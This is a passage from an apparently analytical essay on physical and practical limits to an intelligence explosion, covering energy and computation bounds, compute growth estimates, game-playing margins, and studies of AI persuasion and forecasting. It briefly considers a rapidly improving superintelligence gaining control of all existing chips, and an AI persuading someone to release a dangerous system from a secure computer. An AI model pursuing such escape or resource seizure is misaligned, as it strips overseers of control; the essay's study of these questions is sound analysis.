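Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in principle a computer can work without erasing any. Lloyd recounts that John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, and that Landauer later showed otherwise. An operation has to release heat only if different inputs can lead to the same output. AND, for example, returns 1 only when both input bits are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three inputs, and the information about which one is lost. NOT loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output.

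Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only operations that can run backwards. One of these, the Toffoli gate, can calculate AND while passing both inputs through unchanged. In theory, a *reversible computer* built from such gates needs no minimum amount of energy per operation, though Lloyd notes that it would still have to use energy to erase its errors.

In practice a reversible computer saves energy by running slowly. Hannah Earley, who cofounded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed for half the power. If the pattern holds at lower speeds, a hundredfold saving takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of full speed. This suits AI, as Quanta Magazine (2025) points out, because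 AI already divides its work among many processors. But it only helps someone who has plenty of chips and too little electricity. If chips are scarce, as they would be at the start of an intelligence explosion, running each one more slowly makes the shortage worse.

Reversible chips were still at the demonstration stage in 2026. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire had earlier claimed that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it. Earley told eeNews Europe that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple and consisted of basic circuits such as adders. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early silicon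 as proof of concept. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years, but a 30% saving is about as much as ordinary chips improve in a year, and it is a very long way from beating Landauer's limit.

### The most that one kilogram could do

A second limit concerns speed. Quantum mechanics says that a system with energy E needs a certain minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, which it must do to flip a bit. Whatever its design, a computer can therefore do no more than

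2E / πħ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the energy the computer contains, and an operation doesn't have to use it up. Dividing the work among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd applies this to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. It contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so it could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody could build it, because it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would take a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine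 for sequential work.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could flip it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Even if one FLOP takes 10,000 of these simple operations, the kilogram could perform 10³⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to do the work of one human brain, so by that estimate the kilogram could do the work of 10²¹ brains.

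Without almost perfect reversible computing, heat would rule this out long before the quantum limit did. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The limit on memory is even less of an obstacle. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

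2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in one litre, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit, and Lloyd estimates that his laptop could actually store about 2 × 10³¹. One bit per nucleus would give 10²⁵. A language model with 10 trillion parameters of 16 bits each needs only 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

Accessing so much memory would be harder than storing it. Reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits a second would take over 3,000 years, so the machine would need an enormous number of connections working at once.

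### Large machines and the speed of light

A larger machine can use more energy and shed more heat, but its parts are further apart, and signals between them can't travel faster than light. Epoch AI (2025) reports that the largest data centre campuses will soon cover a fifth of the area of Manhattan, which would make them about 3.4 kilometres across. The table compares the signal delay across such a campus with that across larger structures. The first three rows assume signals in nerves or optical fibre, and the last assumes light in empty space.

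| System | Time for a signal to cross | Compared with a brain | Same delay for a mind a million times faster than ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 15 cm | 1.25 milliseconds | the same | not applicable |
| Data centre campus, 3.4 km | 17 microseconds | 70 times shorter | 17 seconds |
| Opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km | 0.1 seconds | 80 times longer | 28 hours |
| Earth's orbit, 300 million km across | 17 minutes | 800,000 times longer | 32 years |

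The last column shows the delay in terms of the mind's own thinking time. A mind that did a year's thinking in half a minute could run inside one building and still coordinate its parts fairly well. If it were spread around the Earth, each part would do more than a day's thinking before hearing from the far side. A machine the size of Earth's orbit could hardly think as one mind at that speed. It would work more like a civilization, with local groups that solved their own problems and occasionally exchanged results. In Bostrom's terms, it would be a collective superintelligence, and more matter and energy would add members without making any of them think better.

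Engineers already face a milder version of the problem. Training a neural network takes a long series of updates, each of which starts from the result of the last. Extra chips can process more examples per update, but beyond some number, more examples hardly improve the update, and the signals still have to pass through every layer. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that with current methods and chips such as Nvidia's H100, the hardware sits idle more and more of the time above 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above 10³¹ FLOP become infeasible. Better hardware or training methods could raise both thresholds.

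### Thirty-three orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much further AI could advance before it reached physical limits, leaving aside wars, regulation and the difficulty of the research. They measure this room for growth in effective compute and add up four parts. They describe their work as a rough research note.

The first part is software. They assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP (a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for some 30 years) and that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP is equally useful in both, GPT-6 would learn about five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least that much.

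They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and brains had to evolve within biological constraints. This brings the total for software to 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The second part is chips, whose energy efficiency could improve by about 6 orders of magnitude as they approach Landauer's limit, or by about 2 with present technology. The third is energy on Earth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could rise about a hundredfold, and that solar power could multiply the energy the economy captures by about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing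 all the energy the Sun emits would multiply it by about another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 (range 9 to 17) | 13 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 19 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| The rest of the Sun's energy | 9 | 33 |

In their later work on the three feedback loops, Davidson and colleagues translate these numbers into generations of GPT models. Recently, each thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced roughly one jump as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. At that rate, the remaining room for improvement in software would allow about four more such jumps, and the room in chips another two. This assumes that ability keeps rising with computation as it has recently.

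The energy estimates are physical limits, not plans. The world economy uses roughly 20 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Since February 2025, AI has also used up some of its room to grow. It now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 35 gigawatts, it would use about 1% of the world's electricity and could grow only 10- to 30-fold before reaching the share that Davidson and colleagues had in mind. The loss of half an order of magnitude, or even a whole one, makes little difference on a scale of 33 orders of magnitude.

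### The assumption about GPT-6

The least certain number in the estimate is the 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training compute would grow as much between GPT-4 and GPT-6 as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, but according to Epoch AI, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

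GPT-6 now exists, and training it probably took far less than 10²⁹ FLOP. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the training run, its largest so far, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run averaged 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ at that rate would take 32 years. The real total could easily be several times higher, since a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers, but it's hard to see how it could be a hundred times higher.

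Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, one of the largest under construction, to manage over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's every month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy even this whole site for almost two years.

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that figure instead of 10²⁹ shrinks the gap between models and people from 5 orders of magnitude to about 2.7. The range for software becomes 6.7 to 14.7 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10.7, and the total with energy on Earth falls from 24 to just under 22.

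Whether this correction is right depends on how much training compute AI needs to reach the human level, which the later version of the estimate defines as the ability of top human experts. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP already reaches that level, the gap is 2.7. If it takes a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, the gap is 5, but the process can't start until someone can afford a run 200 times larger.

The gap also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10¹³ FLOP per second, a human lifetime amounts to 10²² FLOP, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has used 4.7 orders of magnitude more. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the difference is only 0.7 orders of magnitude. Comparing a model's training with one human lifetime is also a little unfair to the model, because a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Engineers would have to discover something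 equally good before models could learn as efficiently as a child does, although they would need to discover it only once.

After the correction, most of the room for software improvement comes from the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues add for surpassing the brain. That range is a judgement about a kind of learner nobody has seen. The brain's existence is good evidence for the first few orders of magnitude, but the evidence for the rest is mostly that the brain has obvious faults.

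### What a gigawatt could run

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, which is enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a gigawatt gives 10²² FLOP per second. If the brain's work is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and software used computation as well as the brain does, such a data centre could run the equivalent of ten million people thinking at normal speed.

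Real data centres fall short of the round figure of 10¹³ operations per joule. The New Carlisle data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and, by Epoch AI's count, the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the site can do about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is about an eighth of what it would do at 10¹³ operations per joule. Some of the power goes to cooling and other equipment, and many of the chips are less efficient than the newest ones.

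| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Brains per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 million |
| Round figure for today's chips | 10¹³ | 10 million |
| Best possible CMOS chips, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 billion |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 trillion |

A gigawatt would power 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. The brain is still five times as energy-efficient as the round figure for today's chips, but Landauer's limit allows about 600,000 times the brain's efficiency. With the best possible CMOS chips and good enough software, a single large site could do more than half as much thinking as the whole human population. Physics allows machines on Earth to exceed all of humanity in raw computation.

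### Ord's list of ceilings

An intelligence explosion could level off long before it reached any of these physical limits. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord complains that people sometimes tacitly assume it would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient. He lists six kinds of ceiling:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and some things would remain unpredictable.
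- *Intelligence per unit of resource.* With perfect hardware and algorithms, a machine would still have only one star's energy to work with. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but spreading to them would be slow.
- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, as the table shows for CMOS.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same computer.
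- *Training data.* Much knowledge about how to do things has never been put into words, so a very intelligent system might have no way to learn some skills.
- *Earlier limits.* The climb could stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

Only the first two ceilings are absolute. A sufficiently good inventor could get past the limits of one type of hardware or algorithm by finding a different type, and an AI that was stuck might be such an inventor. How quickly it could do so would depend on what it needed. A new algorithm could run on existing chips within days, while a new kind of chip needs new factories. Missing data may also take a long time to collect if it has to come from experiments or from watching people work.

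The limit on neural networks, which is unknown, matters most for the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude, because that estimate covers software in general. If neural networks can gain only four orders of magnitude, for example, gaining the other nine would require inventing a replacement for them.

The research equation can't reveal a ceiling either. In that equation, diminishing returns slow A down but never stop it, which Ord describes as a by-product of its simple form. He suggests adding a term that starts small and later dominates. For exponential growth with a ceiling at K, this gives

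dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The growth rate is then k(1 − A/K). When A reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at 90% of its original rate. The rate has halved by the time A reaches half the ceiling, only a little over two doublings later. If each doubling took a month, a developer would have about ten weeks' warning that growth was about to end. Steady progress is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. Ord adds that the slowdown could come from strain, as a system grows too large and complicated to improve, in which case different explosions might end at different levels.

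### What a sudden rise could use

A rise to superintelligence that takes only months leaves no time to use most of the growth in computation that physics allows. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres take up to two years to build, and the single-site records for power and computing capacity double every ten and seven months respectively. The combined capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate it grows about 1.6-fold in six months, or 0.2 orders of magnitude, while physics allows 6 orders of magnitude from better chips and 14 from more energy.

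Money alone couldn't make computation grow much faster in the short run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips and that demand exceeds supply. Superintelligent engineers might design a better factory in a week, but someone would still have to build it.

A developer could get more computing power sooner by taking it from other uses. By late 2025, customers had received AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s, roughly 20 times the capacity of New Carlisle. A project that started with one site of that size and somehow gained control of all those chips would increase its computing power by 1.3 orders of magnitude. A government might attempt something like this in an emergency. A company could do a little of it by moving its own chips from serving customers to research.

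Almost everything else would have to come from software. The midpoint of 10.7 orders of magnitude leaves plenty of room for the thousandfold software gain in Davidson and colleagues' bumpy scenario and for the gain of a millionfold or more in their rapid one. Even the low end of the corrected range, 6.7, is just enough for a millionfold gain. At the recent rate of growth, hardware would take more than seven years to improve a thousandfold.

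A superintelligence that arrived within months would therefore run on roughly the chips and power stations that existed when its rapid improvement began, and it would give off millions of times more heat per operation than physics requires. Better chips and more energy could make it much more intelligent, but that would take years or decades, and by then its rivals could be building as well.

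## How far greater intelligence improves results

The laws of physics allow machines to become much more intelligent than people, but greater intelligence improves results only as far as the task allows. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, but machines can play chess far better than the best people. How much a superintelligence could achieve depends partly on how many tasks are like chess rather than noughts and crosses.

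### Games with a perfect score

Noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so even a player of unlimited intelligence can only draw against someone who has learned the right moves. *Checkers Is Solved* (Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play also leads to a draw in checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

The best human checkers player was already close to this ceiling. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, played 39 games against Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team had built. He won four, lost two and drew the other 33. A perfect player would never have lost to him, but might well have drawn most of the games too.

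Everyday tasks such as sorting a list or adding a column of numbers also have a perfect score. A machine can do them faster or more cheaply than a careful person, but it can't give a more correct answer.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately makes the forecast useful for two more days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20. Raye points out in a personal essay, *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, that past a certain point nobody could build the instruments for the next improvement.

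Better measurements seem to help even less in predicting the weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, no number of halvings would add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting the weather on a particular day at about two weeks.

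Machine learning has improved weather forecasts within this limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim then used GraphCast to question the limit itself. They adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts of 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody could forecast this way in practice, because the adjustments require knowing the later weather. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by 21% at most, so some of the adjustments must have compensated for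 GraphCast's own faults.

Such models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors that limits how far ahead weather can be predicted. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but experiments with these models don't overturn it.

### Knowledge that has to wait for experiments

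Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug recover more often. The drug may help them, or doctors may prefer to give it to patients who are already recovering. If the records contain only who took the drug and who recovered, both explanations fit equally well, however many patients there are. Raye imagines a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected, and argues that it would still have to leave the room to settle some questions of cause and effect. But dates and other details in the records can often rule an explanation out.

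A more intelligent scientist could need far fewer experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and that a test takes a week but also works on a mixture. Testing the compounds one at a time would take almost ten years on average. Testing half of the remaining candidates as one mixture each week would take ten weeks. Numbering the compounds in binary and running ten tests at once would take only one week. The first mixture would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on, so each result would give one digit of the right compound's number.

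A method that relies on a week-long test takes at least a week. Finding out whether a treatment prevents a disease from returning for five years may take five years, unless someone finds an earlier sign that predicts the outcome well. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly would therefore know at first only what it could work out from existing data and quick experiments.

### Problems that grow too fast

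Some problems quickly become unmanageable as they get larger. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, so a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need almost two years to check them all. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years.

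Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the problem's size. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one is hard. For instance, it may be hard to find a route shorter than 10,000 kilometres through a given set of cities, but anybody can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.

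Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can always find the salesman's shortest route in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities. Some exact methods avoid checking every route, but in the worst case their work still roughly doubles with each extra city. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Even Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which would do about 5 × 10³⁵ times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, could handle only about 120 more cities than a computer running at that estimated speed.

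Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against an intelligence explosion, long before his 2026 calculations about AI research. He reasoned that if designing a mind takes effort proportional to the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The AI's successor would then be about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. The writer Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, which would give it an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. The AI also wouldn't be limited to a fixed amount of computing power.

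Gwern also reconstructs a more general version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent needs to do are hard in this way.
2. So the best agent can handle only slightly larger problems than other agents.
3. Handling slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

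Gwern thinks each of these steps is questionable or false. The proofs behind the first step usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while a practical problem may need only a good answer in a typical case. Computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest length.

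Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, shows how useful an approximation can be. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, without simulating the physics exactly. It learned from well over 100,000 known structures, which experimenters had spent decades collecting.

The second step fails because complexity theory describes how quickly the work grows as problems get larger, not how good two particular agents are at solving them. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems.

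But good approximations also limit a superintelligence's advantage, because people can use them too. If an ordinary computer finds a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, no mind can shorten it by more than 0.05%. Gwern replies that small improvements can be worth a lot when there is competition. Suppose a delivery company spends half its revenue on transport and keeps 4% of revenue as profit. Cutting transport costs by 2% saves 1% of revenue, which raises profits by a quarter.

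Small advantages also add up when a contest has many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the games are independent and that the loser doesn't adapt or copy the winner's methods. Companies and governments do adapt, so a small advantage may not last long enough to make much difference. Even so, Gwern's reply to the complexity argument seems convincing, since an agent can be far from optimal and still beat everyone else.

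### Large margins in chess and Go

Chess ratings rise only slowly with computing power, as Felten pointed out, but the rise continued well past the human level. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top chess program in 2016. The standard formula turns the difference of 476 points into an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

Komodo should therefore take about 94% of the points against Carlsen at his best. If it won 94% of the games and drew none, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Programs have become stronger since then, but their ratings come mostly from games against each other, so comparisons with human ratings are rough.

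Handicap games avoid this difficulty. In January 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, and gave him an advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. It still won the match by 2½ points to 1½.

The best Go professionals turned out not to be near perfect play, even though people had studied the game for more than two thousand years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, by four games to one in 2016. Within a year a stronger version had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Gwern notes that machines greatly surpassed people at Go even though the game is very hard in the sense of complexity theory.

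A system that wins by a large margin on average can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a superhuman Go system. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with a strategy that human amateurs can easily beat. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

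### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Machines' large lead over people in chess and Go might be unusual. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines can greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks that require thinking. Speed is the most important human limit in games like chess, but they think it is irrelevant in most areas. In those areas, they expect much of the error to be unavoidable because the events involve chance, and they think people are already close to the lowest error possible.

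Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think this is particularly true of humans working in teams, and especially of those with simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admit that making the prediction precise takes some care, because it's unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

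### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a policy that might come up in British politics, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

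The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

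| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

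The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did as well as the coached debaters. The more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

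This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters, because it mattered a lot in a text conversation. The result also partly supports them, because at the same speed the machine was no better than well-trained people. An AI that can write faster is still more persuasive in practice, but the study gives no evidence of arguments that no human could have thought of.

The policy survey doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a survey. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity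 without being persuaded. Getting someone to hand over their savings, or to let a dangerous AI system out of a secure computer, could be much harder.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, and the human effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations. The study covered only text conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in a courtroom might still be more persuasive than any current AI.

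### Forecasting

Forecasting shows irreducible error more directly. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and we score forecasts by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets 0.22. Perfect judgement lowers the penalty by only 0.01, because the remaining 0.21 comes from chance.

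But apparent chance may only be missing information. Suppose better research could divide many such events into two groups, where two thirds have a 95% chance of happening and the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the groups apart gets an average penalty of only 0.085. Whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right therefore depends on how much useful information the best people still miss.

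AI systems have a clear advantage in finding information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

The fairest published contest between human and bot teams comes from Metaculus, a website for forecasting competitions. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 higher, so the result doesn't show which team was better. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the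 bot team had been 20 points behind.

AIs then did better in an open tournament. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in July that forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 15% chance. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

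In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores came from a single exercise in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but its objection is reasonable.

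None of this refutes the prediction, because matching trained people isn't meaningfully outperforming them. The tournaments also included many questions about business and technology, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, whereas the prediction concerns geopolitics. It would be refuted if AI clearly and repeatedly beat a team of professionals on geopolitical questions. Alexander thinks the question should be settled within two years, because AI will either level off near the best people or keep improving.

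Some evidence suggests that forecasters are close to a ceiling on accuracy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. No forecaster, human or machine, reliably beat the market price they had been shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. However, a market price combines the knowledge of many people, some of whom may be using AI.

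Some market prices can be beaten. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is weaker evidence than a tournament, because it is the story of one of the most successful traders, chosen after the fact. Alexander attributes profits like these partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits.

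AI forecasters may also be weaker at questions that matter more for decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year before the article they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

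### Mathematics

Mathematical ability has no known ceiling near the human level, and mathematical results are easier to verify than those in many other fields. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Without a formal proof, a company's claim to have solved a problem needs confirmation from independent mathematicians.

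In July 2025, the judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad confirmed that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Several students solved all six. Because scores are capped, the contest couldn't measure how far a machine surpassed the best students even if one did.

Unsolved problems avoid this ceiling. In January 2026, AI systems produced a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the proof checker Lean verified it. Mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, but noted that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. *Tetlock Among the Machines* makes the stronger claim that language models can now solve important open problems.

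If an AI system produces a verified proof of an open problem, it has done something no person had done, but we can't tell from that alone how large its advantage over people is. Thousands of mathematicians may have failed at the problem, or hardly anyone may have tried it. A better measure would be to give AI systems and leading specialists the same new problems, with enough time for both, and compare how many each could solve.

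### Ranking first with a small margin

A ceiling that people have already reached produces a tie, so it can't place us above a machine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI system could match us at forecasting, beat us at chess and mathematics, and still be the most intelligent entity known. But it might never fit Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because no system can greatly exceed people at tasks where people are already close to the limit. (How large a margin looks also depends on the scale one uses.)

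A small lead in intelligence can be worth more when others are competing. A farmer with a slightly better forecast of next month's rain harvests slightly more grain, but a trader with the same forecast can profit every day from people who don't have it, until they catch up or stop trading.

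## Whether intelligence can be ranked and extrapolated

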